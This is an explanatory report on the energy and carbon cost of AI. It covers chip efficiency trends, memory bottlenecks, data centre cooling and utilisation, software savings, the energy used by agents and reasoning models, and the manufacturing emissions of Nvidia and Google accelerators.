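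Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, so overhead used about 95% of the energy. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in response to one instruction. On the early versions, such an instruction did about 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same 30 of overhead. This reduced overhead to about a fifth of the total, so eliminating it entirely would save only about a fifth of the energy.

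Designers have since tried to make moving data inside the chip more efficient. According to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), Nvidia's Hopper generation added a unit that moves blocks of data between the main memory and the small memories on the chip, and Blackwell added a memory for the running totals of matrix calculations. More specialised chips could bring further gains. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that different uses of AI agents need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory, so one design cannot suit them all. It gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example of a chip for only part of the job. However, a chip specialised for one kind of work may stand idle when the work changes.

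**Finer manufacturing** is the only source on Dally's list that has continued to produce gains for decades, but those gains are now slow. A factor of 2.5 in ten years is less than 10% a year. TSMC advertises a 25–30% cut in power at equal speed for its newest process, N2, compared with the one before it. If such a step comes every two and a half to three years, it raises computing per watt by 10–15% a year. Manufacturers can repeat it for some time, though each step costs more than the last.

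Placing memory closer to the processor saves energy. Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it, because each bit has to charge a wire, and longer wires take more charge. Horowitz estimated that fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times the energy of a multiplication. High-bandwidth memory, which sits millimetres from the processor in the same package, needs roughly 4 picojoules per bit, compared with 20 to 40 in Horowitz's estimate.

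Faster links between chips save energy less directly, by reducing the time that chips spend waiting for each other. Nvidia sells the same Blackwell Ultra silicon in groups of 72 linked chips and in groups of eight. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports modelling by Epoch AI in which each chip in the larger group can do about 1.9 times as much work for AI agents. Engineers can still bring memory closer by stacking it directly on top of the processor, but that would leave hardly any distance to save. The main obstacle to stacking is heat, which the processor then has to shed through the memory.

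The factor of 2 from skipping zeros is the least dependable of Dally's four factors. It requires two of every four numbers in a model to be zero, and developers rarely prepare their models that way. Chip makers still often include it in their advertised speeds, which are then twice what most users could reach.

### Faster chips that draw more power

The table gives peak 8-bit speeds, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. Most of the figures come from the chips' makers. Analysts have reported Rubin's power as 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the operating mode. Google does not publish power ratings for its TPUs, so the TPU v5p entry uses the 331 watts that Schneider and colleagues measured, which makes it look too efficient compared with chips listed at their rated power.

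| Chip | Year | Peak speed (10¹⁵ operations/s) | Rated power (W) | Operations per joule (10¹²) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.62 | 400 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 700 | 2.8 | 3.35 |
| B200 (rack version) | 2024 | 5.0 | 1,200 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| B300 (rack version) | 2025 | 5.0 | 1,400 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 1,800–2,300 | 7.6–9.7 | 22 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 0.92 | 331 (measured) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
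| TPUv7 | 2025 | 4.6 | not published | – | 7.4 |

From the A100 to Rubin, peak speed rose 28-fold. Efficiency rose five- to sixfold, or 30–36% a year, and power per chip rose four- to sixfold. Measured in doublings, roughly half of the increase in speed came from drawing more power. A company that replaces its A100s one for one with Rubins therefore needs more power for its chips, despite the gain in efficiency.

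Power per chip used to grow slowly. In the 2023 study, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and efficiency every 3.0 years, which implies that rated power rose about 7% a year. The same calculation gives a wrong result if the two trends come from different samples. For example, Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 36% annual growth in 16-bit speed. Combined with 40% annual growth in the efficiency of leading chips, this would mean that chips draw less power every year, which the table contradicts.

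Part of the recent jump in power per chip comes from counting two pieces of silicon as one chip. Manufacturing equipment cannot print a piece larger than about 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI processors have come close to that limit. From Blackwell on, Nvidia has joined two large pieces in one package. Power per piece was 700 watts in the H100, 600 in the B200 and 700 in the B300, and is 900 to 1,150 in Rubin.

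Which of the two Blackwell versions is more efficient depends on the number format. On 8-bit numbers, the B300 is 14% less efficient than the B200 because it runs at the same speed but has a higher rated power. Nvidia redesigned the B300 for 4-bit numbers, and on those it is 29% more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 4-bit peaks for the 72-chip racks that work out at 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each B200 and 15 × 10¹⁵ for each B300.

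### Why peak figures mislead

A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrive as fast as its arithmetic units can process them, and memory has often been too slow for that. According to the 2023 study, the computing speed of machine learning chips doubled every 2.3 years, but the capacity and speed of their memory doubled only about every four years. At those rates, computing speed grows about 11-fold in eight years while memory speed grows fourfold, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall.

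How much a chip's computing per watt matters depends on the task. A language model answers a request in two stages, called prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the request together, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. During decoding, it writes the reply one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 B200s. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them all takes 0.9 milliseconds even at the rack's full memory speed of 576 terabytes per second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time.

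Operators work around this by serving many users at once, because reading the model once can then produce a token for each of them. They can also let the arithmetic units start on new requests while the memory is being used for replies. With requests of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, about 870 users have to share the rack before arithmetic becomes the limit. Below that number, a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would not serve more users.

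Real systems don't reach these theoretical speeds either. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, the best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data with each other. Memory may be becoming less of a bottleneck, though, because the total memory speed of the world's installed AI chips has grown about 4.1-fold a year and their computing power 3.4-fold.

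Running chips with too little work can waste even more energy than slow memory. Nexithon Technologies cites results that the benchmarking organisation MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. A system handling 1,536 requests at a time produced about 48,900 tokens per second, while one handling five produced about 800. Output fell by a factor of 61, but power can't have fallen nearly as far. If an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, as Smith and colleagues assume, power fell at most fivefold, so each token took at least 12 times as much energy, provided that both tests used the same number of chips. The lightly loaded system replied to each user much faster, at 161 tokens per second instead of 32. Operators who promise quick answers therefore get much lower efficiency than the specifications suggest.

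### Counting work for agents

To account for these limits, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It measures capacity for running agents, counting memory and links as well as arithmetic. Its unit is the GB300, the rack version of the B300, rather than the H100-equivalent. One GB300 counts as about 25 H100s on the index, though it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Its rated power is twice that of an H100, so its efficiency is about 12 times as high by the index and 1.25 times as high by peak arithmetic.

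Memory capacity explains much of the gap, which is too wide for either arithmetic or memory speed to explain. Kimi K2.6, for example, fills 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s, leaving 140 for the records of users' conversations. A long conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server has room for about 31, or four per chip. Linking more chips reduces the share of memory the model takes up. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and still needs only one copy of the model, so it can hold about 4,500 such conversations, or 62 per chip.

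In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and calculated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If the 8-bit efficiency of all chips in use also improved by about 30%, agent work per watt rose roughly 2.3-fold, a gain several times larger than the usual estimates.

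That result is new and rests on a model of how chips behave. Epoch AI's own earlier model, from May 2026, had the world's inference capacity growing more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, which was no faster than computing power. But that calculation considered only Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks, so it left out the gain from replacing eight-chip servers, and it covered a trend longer than a single year. Even the higher figure would be below the growth in use, since the May analysis found that the number of tokens processed was growing around tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers.

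Measurements on real hardware support a large efficiency gain for agents. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of measured power while responding quickly enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. That is a 24-fold improvement. The results per chip were 57.5 and 1.4 agents, which implies that each GB300 drew about 940 watts and each H200 about 540, well below their power ratings.

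Nvidia's own figures vary much more. The company reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with the larger Kimi K3. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin produced up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt in Nvidia's own tests. On peak 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's advantage is only two- to threefold. The 30-fold figure applies when each user receives 160 tokens per second. The GB300 can deliver that speed to only a few users at a time, so its output per megawatt is very low. Rubin's advantage would presumably be smaller at lower speeds. The gains for agents are real, but one demanding test is a poor guide to how much electricity a whole fleet of chips will save.

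### Physical limits

*Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, projected that the speed of GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. Nvidia's L40 had already reached 9 × 10¹³. The projection assumed that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It covers only speed, and efficiency could still rise after transistors stop shrinking if chips used fewer bits per number or had better memory.

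Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the limit on chip efficiency in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips. They added up the least energy such a chip could lose to leakage, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. Their central estimate for the maximum is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency they assumed for chips at the time.

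The gap is still about that wide after three years of progress. NVIDIA gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or between 2.2 and 2.8 × 10¹³ per joule, which leaves a gap of a factor of about 170 to 220. The 2023 comparison must have used an efficiency figure for that year's chips close to Rubin's today, probably because those chips had no 4-bit arithmetic and the researchers had to convert from other formats.

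The limit applies only to CMOS. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An operation at the estimated CMOS limit would use about 70,000 times that much energy. A different technology could in principle get closer to Landauer's minimum, but none is close to replacing CMOS in AI chips.

A 200-fold improvement in computing per watt would take about 16 years at 40% a year and about 23 years at 26%. Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year increases 200-fold in less than six years.

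## Savings in data centres and software

Better data centres and software can save electricity, as better chips can. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of computing jobs run by the world's data centres grew more than sixfold while their electricity use barely rose, partly because operators used more of each server's capacity and wasted less on cooling. AI companies today have much less to gain from more efficient buildings. Their software has improved far faster than their hardware, but they have also begun to offer services that need far more computing.

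### When efficiency nearly kept pace

In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Eric Masanet and four co-authors estimated the electricity use of the world's data centres. According to a summary by one co-author, Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), electricity use rose from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, or about 6%. Over the same period, the number of compute instances, the virtual computers that run on physical servers, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Data traffic grew 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold.

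This means the number of instances grew by 26% a year while the energy used by each fell by 20% a year. A 20% fall in energy per instance is the same as a 25% gain in instances per kilowatt-hour, so the two trends almost cancelled out. Computing per watt in today's AI chips improves at a similar or faster rate, 23–40% a year. Efficiency kept pace in the 2010s because demand grew by only 26% a year, compared with 150% for the AI compute sold since 2024. The comparison is rough, since an instance in 2018 probably did more work than one in 2010.

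Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, give three causes: more efficient servers and storage drives, fuller use of each server, and a move to very large data centres with better cooling. Servers were used more fully because of virtualisation, which lets one machine run many separate applications. The number of physical servers rose only 30%, so the number of servers per compute instance fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

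Running fewer, busier servers saves energy because an idle server still draws a lot of power. Smith and colleagues assume that a conventional server draws at least 30% of its maximum power when idle, and that its power rises linearly as it gets busier. At 30%, five servers that are each 10% busy together draw 1.85 times the maximum power of one server. If one server does all this work instead, it is 50% busy and draws 0.65 times its maximum, a saving of 65%. Operators can't repeat this consolidation many times, because no server can be more than 100% busy.

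The 6% figure comes from a model, since nobody compiles official statistics on the world's data centres. Masanet's team multiplied the number of installed devices of each type by the energy each uses. Other researchers had scaled up older estimates in line with internet traffic or investment, and some concluded that electricity use had doubled since 2010. Scaling up in this way captures growth in demand but misses most of the gains in efficiency. According to *How much energy do data centers use?*, a review of 258 estimates considered only two global models credible, one by Masanet's team and the other by a group led by Ralph Hintemann. Their figures for 2020 were 196 and 400 TWh, so the plateau is less certain than the 6% figure suggests.

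Mytton reports in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, but that their consumption began to climb around 2017 and reached 176 TWh in 2023. The *Science* paper had found that the remaining potential for efficiency gains could hold data centres' global electricity use roughly constant while computing doubled once more. That doubling would have taken three years at the growth rate of the 2010s, but it takes nine months if computing grows 2.5-fold a year. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that demand from AI in particular could outpace efficiency gains later in the decade.

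### How little cooling can still save

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) can't fall below 1, because a data centre's total electricity includes that of its computing equipment. Average PUE has fallen much of the way to that limit since 2007. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports the averages from a long-running survey by the Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation. The last column shows the largest possible saving from reducing overhead, 1 − 1/PUE.

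| Facilities | PUE | Largest saving still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average facility, 2007 | 2.50 | 60% |
| Average facility, 2014 | 1.65 | 39% |
| Average facility, 2026 | 1.52 | 34% |
| Average weighted by size, 2026 | 1.36 | 26% |
| American facilities for AI, 2024 | 1.145 | 13% |
| Google's large data centres, 2026 | 1.09 | 8% |

Operators achieved the early improvement cheaply by letting the air supplied to servers get warmer, keeping hot and cold air from mixing, and installing better controls and motors. Once most of them had done this, the average could fall much further only as new buildings replaced old ones, but operators are keeping old ones open to meet demand. More than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in data centres over 15 years old.

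The average per facility understates how efficient the industry has become, because it gives a small company's server room the same weight as a huge new building. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives larger facilities more weight and arrives at a lower average of 1.36. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports that the company reached 1.08 in a recent quarter. A company like Google can design its servers, cooling and buildings together. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud division funded, notes that operators who rent space to many customers have to cool whatever equipment those customers bring.

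AI companies mostly build new facilities, which start near the bottom of the table. At a PUE of 1.145, a facility that eliminated all cooling energy and power losses would save 13% of its electricity. If power demand grows 1.8-fold a year, that saving would offset less than three months of growth. Smith and colleagues expect the PUE of American AI facilities to fall only to 1.136 by 2030.

A data centre's PUE can rise even when its total electricity use falls. For example, a data centre might use 100 units of electricity for its computing equipment and 15 for everything else, a PUE of 1.15. If liquid cooling replaces server fans that used 5 units and adds pumps that use 1, the total falls from 115 to 111. But the PUE rises to 1.17, because the fans counted as computing equipment and the pumps don't. Operators can lower their PUE by evaporating water for cooling, but the ratio doesn't count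 the water used.

PUE also doesn't measure whether the servers are doing useful work. *From Chips to Grids*, published by interface, puts typical utilisation at 30–40% in AI clusters with several customers. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers will average only 20% in 2030, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. If such a server draws 20% of its rated power when idle and 75% when active, it uses about half of its electricity while idle. Doubling its utilisation to 40% would cut the electricity per unit of work by about a third, much more than perfect cooling could save. Utilisation is hard to raise because users want answers immediately and most of them are awake during the same hours.

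### Where the power goes

Accelerators use about 40% of the power in a leading AI data centre at full load, according to Epoch AI. Other server parts, such as ordinary processors, use 22%. Network switches and other computing equipment use 9%, and cooling and power losses account for the remaining 29%. Total power is therefore about 2.5 times the accelerators' power, and Epoch AI applies this multiplier to the accelerators' rated power.

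Epoch AI also used a rougher multiplier of about two when it first released its sales data. Ostrovsky writes only that less than half of the power goes to the chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives the chips a larger share, 50–60% in very large data centres, which implies a multiplier of 1.7 to 2. Google's measurements of its Gemini assistant give a share of 58%, or a multiplier of 1.72.

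Epoch AI's and Google's figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's 2.5 describes a site at full load, and using the yearly average PUE of American AI facilities lowers it to 2.0. For cooling and power losses at full load, Epoch AI averaged two estimates, 44% and 35%, and it took the rest from the specifications of one Nvidia system. Google's figure covers measured electricity rather than rated power and leaves out the data centre's network, which Google considers negligible for text prompts. Without the network, and with Google's PUE of 1.09, Epoch AI's factors multiply to 1.67, which is close to Google's result, although Google also counts idle machines.

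The higher multiplier is therefore better for estimating the size of grid connection a site needs, and a factor of about two is better for estimating its annual electricity use. Using the wrong one changes the estimate by a fifth to a quarter.

### Less energy for the same task

Better buildings can remove only the overhead. Software can reduce the computing itself, and AI developers have several ways to do that.

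One way to make software more efficient is to use a smaller model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one, so that it keeps much of the larger model's ability. Google makes its lighter Gemini models this way. Another way is to use only part of a large model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts but activates only a few for each token, which reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. Quantisation stores a model's parameters in shorter number formats, which chips read and process faster.

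Other methods change how the model runs. Caching saves the intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed, so it doesn't have to start from the beginning for each new token. For a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token request, this cuts the number of tokens processed from about 625,000 to about 1,500. Batching serves many users at once, so they share each reading of the model from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single step, which is faster than writing them one by one.

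Google's study shows how much energy such methods can save in a working service. Its engineers measured electricity at the power supplies of the machines that run the Gemini assistant, including the supporting models that rank and classify text. They added the energy of idle machines and the building's overhead, then divided the total by the number of prompts. A median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh): 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory, and 0.02 each for idle machines and overhead. Counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres gives 0.10 Wh. Neither figure includes training, users' devices or the networks outside the data centre.

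Google calculated its median by averaging the energy per prompt for each model, ranking the models by that average, and taking the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose a light model answers 55% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each, and a heavy one answers the rest at 5 Wh. The median by this method is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is about 2.4 Wh. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean. The median is a fair description of a typical prompt, but total electricity use depends on the mean.

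Google attributes most of the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over one year to better models, which account for a factor of 23, and a further factor of 1.4 to busier machines. Together these explain a 32-fold fall, which leaves almost nothing for new chips or better cooling. The fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, which is high compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical prompt to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that same month. Part of Google's gain probably came from fixing an inefficient service, and other companies may have had less to fix. In 2026, Google was still citing the reduction from that one year.

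The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported a similar trend for the whole industry in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026), with the energy used per AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA credits software with some of the largest and fastest savings, often without new investment. Hardware improvements spread more slowly because companies have to buy the new chips and build facilities that can cool them.

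The IEA does not show how it derived the tenfold rate, and the trends it cites account for only part of it. The computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The efficiency of leading chips has improved by 30–40% a year. Together these give a nearly fourfold gain, so fuller servers, batching and similar methods would have to contribute another factor of about 2.6. The eight-month estimate is also for training, and savings in running a finished model may be larger or smaller. The tenfold rate is plausible, but it is less well supported than the figures for hardware. If it is right, energy per task halves about 3.3 times a year, and better chips account for less than half of one halving.

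The rate also applies to a task of fixed difficulty, and companies often use the savings for better answers. Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh. In mid-2025, Google reported 0.24 Wh for its median prompt and OpenAI 0.34 Wh for its average one. Ostrovsky's figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the figures don't suggest that an ordinary message now uses a tenth as much energy as a year earlier.

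Software savings affect total electricity use differently from hardware savings, because a chip that runs all day uses about the same electricity whether it answers a thousand prompts or ten thousand. Better software reduces the total only if companies then buy fewer chips or leave some idle, and they have been buying as many as they can get.

### Heavier kinds of use

Many of the new uses of AI need far more energy than a short text reply. Reasoning models write long intermediate notes before they answer. Agents call a model several times for one request, use other programs and check their own work. The IEA estimated the energy that accelerators alone use for a request of each kind:

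| Request | Accelerator energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Text, medium-sized model | 0.05 |
| Text, large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Text with reasoning | 7.6 |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 |

The medium-sized model used about 150 times as much energy with reasoning switched on as without it. An agent with reasoning used 1,000 times as much energy as a simple reply from the same model. Generating an image takes roughly ten times as much energy as a short text reply, and generating a video takes hundreds or thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

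These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The text figures come from a benchmark that runs one request at a time, without the batching that makes real services efficient, so actual energy use is probably lower. The IEA calculated the agent figures from the text ones, assuming four to six calls to the model per task, but real agents may make many more. Accelerators also account for only part of the energy an agent uses. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that ordinary processors, memory, databases and networks do much of the work between calls.

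A person can use much more electricity with an agent than by asking simple text questions. Ritchie doubles the IEA's figure of 50 Wh per task to include the rest of the data centre, and imagines someone who gives an agent four tasks an hour for six hours. That would use 2.4 kWh a day, about as much as one tumble dryer cycle. A hundred simple text questions would use about 30 Wh.

Simple text questions also make up very little of the industry's electricity use. The IEA calculated that 10 billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's reported number in mid-2025, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 Wh each. Ritchie estimates that this is about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025, so total use would hardly change even if text replies took no energy. The rest must go to training, video, agents and less visible uses such as search summaries, recommendations,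 advertising and translation, but companies don't publish a breakdown.

Energy per query can fall while the total rises. In its first year, a hypothetical chatbot company answers 1 billion simple text queries a day at 0.3 Wh each. A year later, every kind of task takes a tenth of the energy, but the company receives five times as many requests, and one in 200 now goes to an agent, which uses 1,000 times as much energy as a text reply. Average energy per query falls to about 0.18 Wh, while daily energy use triples from 300 MWh to about 900 MWh.

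| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text queries per day | 1 billion | 4.975 billion |
| Energy per text query | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
| Agent tasks per day | none | 25 million |
| Energy per agent task | – | 30 Wh |
| Average energy per request | 0.3 Wh | 0.18 Wh |
| Total energy per day | 300 MWh | 899 MWh |

The company uses three times as much electricity as before, even though the median request takes a tenth of the energy it did and the average request takes 40% less. Agent tasks make up 0.5% of its requests but use 83% of its energy. Without them, its electricity use would have halved, because it would be handling five times as many queries at a tenth of the energy each. One agent task in every thousand requests is enough to cancel that saving.

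Google's total electricity use has risen, as this company's has. Google's data centres used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022, according to S&P Global (2026). That total also covers search, video and cloud customers, so the Gemini assistant explains only part of the rise.

The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate for the whole industry. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy needed for a task of fixed difficulty fell tenfold in that time, they did about 15 times as much work. The major providers reported only a threefold increase in active users over the past year. Training takes part of the electricity, but even so, most of the growth must have come from more work per user, whether or not cheaper computing caused it.

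## The carbon and metals spent on making chips

Better chips, buildings and software reduce the electricity that each task takes, but they don't reduce the emissions from making chips. Some of the changes that save electricity add to these emissions, because larger pieces of silicon, finer circuits and more memory next to the processor all take more energy to manufacture. Making one of Nvidia's recent AI chips releases greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as roughly 160 to 280 kg of carbon dioxide. Manufacturing also causes most of the metal depletion over a chip's life.

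### Taking a graphics card apart

A life cycle assessment starts with a list of the materials and energy that go into a product. Analysts then look up the environmental burden of each item in a database. For AI chips, compiling the list is the hard part because manufacturers rarely publish one.

*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) uses its own list, which the researchers made by dismantling an Nvidia A100. They separated the casing, heat sink, circuit board, power converters and main package, which holds the processor and memory. Databases give emissions per square centimetre of silicon, so the researchers dissolved the packaging of the smaller chips in hot sulphuric acid and measured the silicon inside. To find out which metals the card contained, they ground up most of the parts, burned off the plastic at 500°C and analysed the rest in acid. They also added an allowance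 for material that factories lose during production.

Making one A100 causes an estimated 127.6 kg of emissions. The processor and memory account for 82% of this, mainly because chip factories in Taiwan use a lot of electricity from fossil fuels. Air freight and disposal bring the total to 141 kg. Earlier research used a placeholder of 150 kg, which is close to the estimate for the A100, although Schneider and colleagues point out that its original source called it arbitrary.

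Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026) extended this work to eight cards for ADEME, the French environment agency, in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*. The English edition, *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, gives embodied emissions of 60 to 150 kg per card. The team also counted the silicon that factories throw away. They assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, which by a standard formula means that only about 46% of processors as large as the A100's have no defects. This may overstate the waste, because Nvidia can switch off the damaged parts of a processor and still sell it.

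### A formula for other cards

To cover cards that nobody has dismantled, Morand and colleagues use a formula:

manufacturing emissions = processor area × 1.97 kg per cm² + memory × 1.84 kg per gigabyte + 33.4 kg

The constant covers the casing, heat sink, circuit board and transport of materials. An A100 with 8.26 cm² of processor and 40 gigabytes of memory comes to 123 kg, with 16 kg for the processor, 74 kg for the memory and 33 kg for the constant. This is close to the result of Falk's team but doesn't independently confirm that result, because the values for memory and the constant come from the ADEME study.

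The researchers applied the formula to 174 models of Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Emissions per card rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg. Memory capacity grew by around 30% a year, and memory became the largest source of emissions. They used Epoch AI's sales data to estimate that making the AI cards Nvidia sold from the fourth quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024 caused 698 kilotonnes of emissions (range 430 to 1,074).

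Nvidia's own assessments allow a test of the formula. *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* (2025) gives a footprint of 1,312 kg of CO2 equivalent for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kg per chip. Nvidia reports 2,274 kg for a board with eight B200s, or 284 kg per chip.

| Source of emissions (kg per GPU) | H100, Morand and colleagues | H100, Nvidia | B200, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
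| Memory | 176 | 68 | 140 |
| Processor and other chips | 16 | 42 | 80 |
| Everything else | 33 | 54 | 64 |
| Total | 225 | 164 | 284 |

Nearly half the gap between the two H100 totals comes from a difference in memory size. The 225 kg total matches a version with 96 gigabytes, but the H100s on Nvidia's board have 80, for which the formula gives 197 kg. *Towards Green AI* (2024) also gives about 200 kg.

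The formula also assumes that every card stores 1.9 gigabytes per square centimetre of memory silicon, an average for 2015 to 2021. Newer memory fits more into the same area, so the formula overestimates its emissions. It probably underestimates the processor's emissions, because its figure for emissions per square centimetre comes from Intel chips of 2016 and 2017, which had coarser circuits. For the H100, these errors partly cancel out. For a B200, with 180 gigabytes, the formula would give 331 kg for the memory alone, more than Nvidia's total for the whole chip. Morand and colleagues left the B200 and B300 out of their study because they could not find the size of the processors.

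Emissions per chip have therefore probably risen less steeply than the figures of 50 and 200 kg suggest, but they have clearly risen. The estimates based on physical parts or suppliers' data are 128 kg for the A100, 164 kg for the H100 and 284 kg for the B200. The A100 estimate comes from a different team and database than the other two. An outside reviewer checked Nvidia's assessments of the H100 and B200, but the company has not published enough detail for others to repeat them.

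The 698-kilotonne figure may be somewhat high for the same reason. The study's totals imply about 3.1 million cards averaging 226 kg each. At Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per H100, the total would be about 510 kilotonnes, which is well within the published range.

### More carbon per chip, less per operation

Emissions per chip are a poor measure of efficiency if each new chip does much more work. Schneider and colleagues at Google introduced compute carbon intensity, which is a chip's lifetime emissions divided by the number of operations it performs. They counted the operations that TPUs in Google's data centres actually performed, so idle time raises the figure. The table shows only embodied emissions, including each chip's share of those from the host server and the building.

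| Chip | Year | Embodied emissions per chip (kg) | Embodied emissions per 10¹⁸ operations (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | 2020 | 386 | 114 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 402 | 103 |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 692 | 38 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 693 | 79 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 1,101 | 58 |

The first three chips belong to Google's general-purpose line and the last two to its more powerful line. In both lines, embodied emissions rose per chip but fell per operation. A v6e has 72% higher embodied emissions than a v5e but does 4.7 times as much work, so its emissions per operation are 63% lower. Much of the increase per chip came from the host server, whose memory tripled to 1,536 gigabytes.

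Nvidia also reports that manufacturing emissions per 10¹⁸ operations fell by 24% between the H100 and the B200, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams. These values are far below Google's because Nvidia leaves out the host server and the building and assumes much heavier use. Its figures match four years of uninterrupted work at the highest advertised speed, which counts the doubling gained by skipping zeros. Google's v6e chips averaged about a tenth of their peak speed. The 24% fall is informative, but Nvidia's grams per operation are not a realistic estimate for a working data centre.

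Neither company's improvement is fast enough to offset the growth in sales. From the v4i to the v6e, embodied emissions per operation fell by two-thirds in four years, an average of 24% a year. If all chips improved at that rate while the compute sold grew 2.5-fold a year, total manufacturing emissions would still grow about 1.9-fold a year.

Nvidia's sales suggest a similar growth rate. Making the roughly 1.2 million chips it sold in the fourth quarter of 2025 caused about 340 kilotonnes of emissions, if each caused as much as a B200. In the year that Morand and colleagues studied, the average was about 130 kilotonnes a quarter, assuming 164 kg per card. By these estimates, emissions grew about 1.8-fold a year, though both figures treat a mix of chip models as if they were all the same.

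### Manufacturing's share of the total

Schneider and colleagues calculated the emissions from powering a TPU v6e for six years under different assumptions. The chip's embodied emissions are 692 kg in every case, so their share of the total rises as the electricity gets cleaner.

| Electricity | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions from electricity (kg) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the local grids, 2023 | 366 | 5,759 | 11% |
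| With credit for clean energy on the same grid in the same hour | 212 | 3,305 | 17% |
| With credit for all clean energy bought that year | 135 | 2,141 | 24% |
| Hypothetical: 90% clean in every data centre, matched by the hour | about 31 | 509 | 58% |

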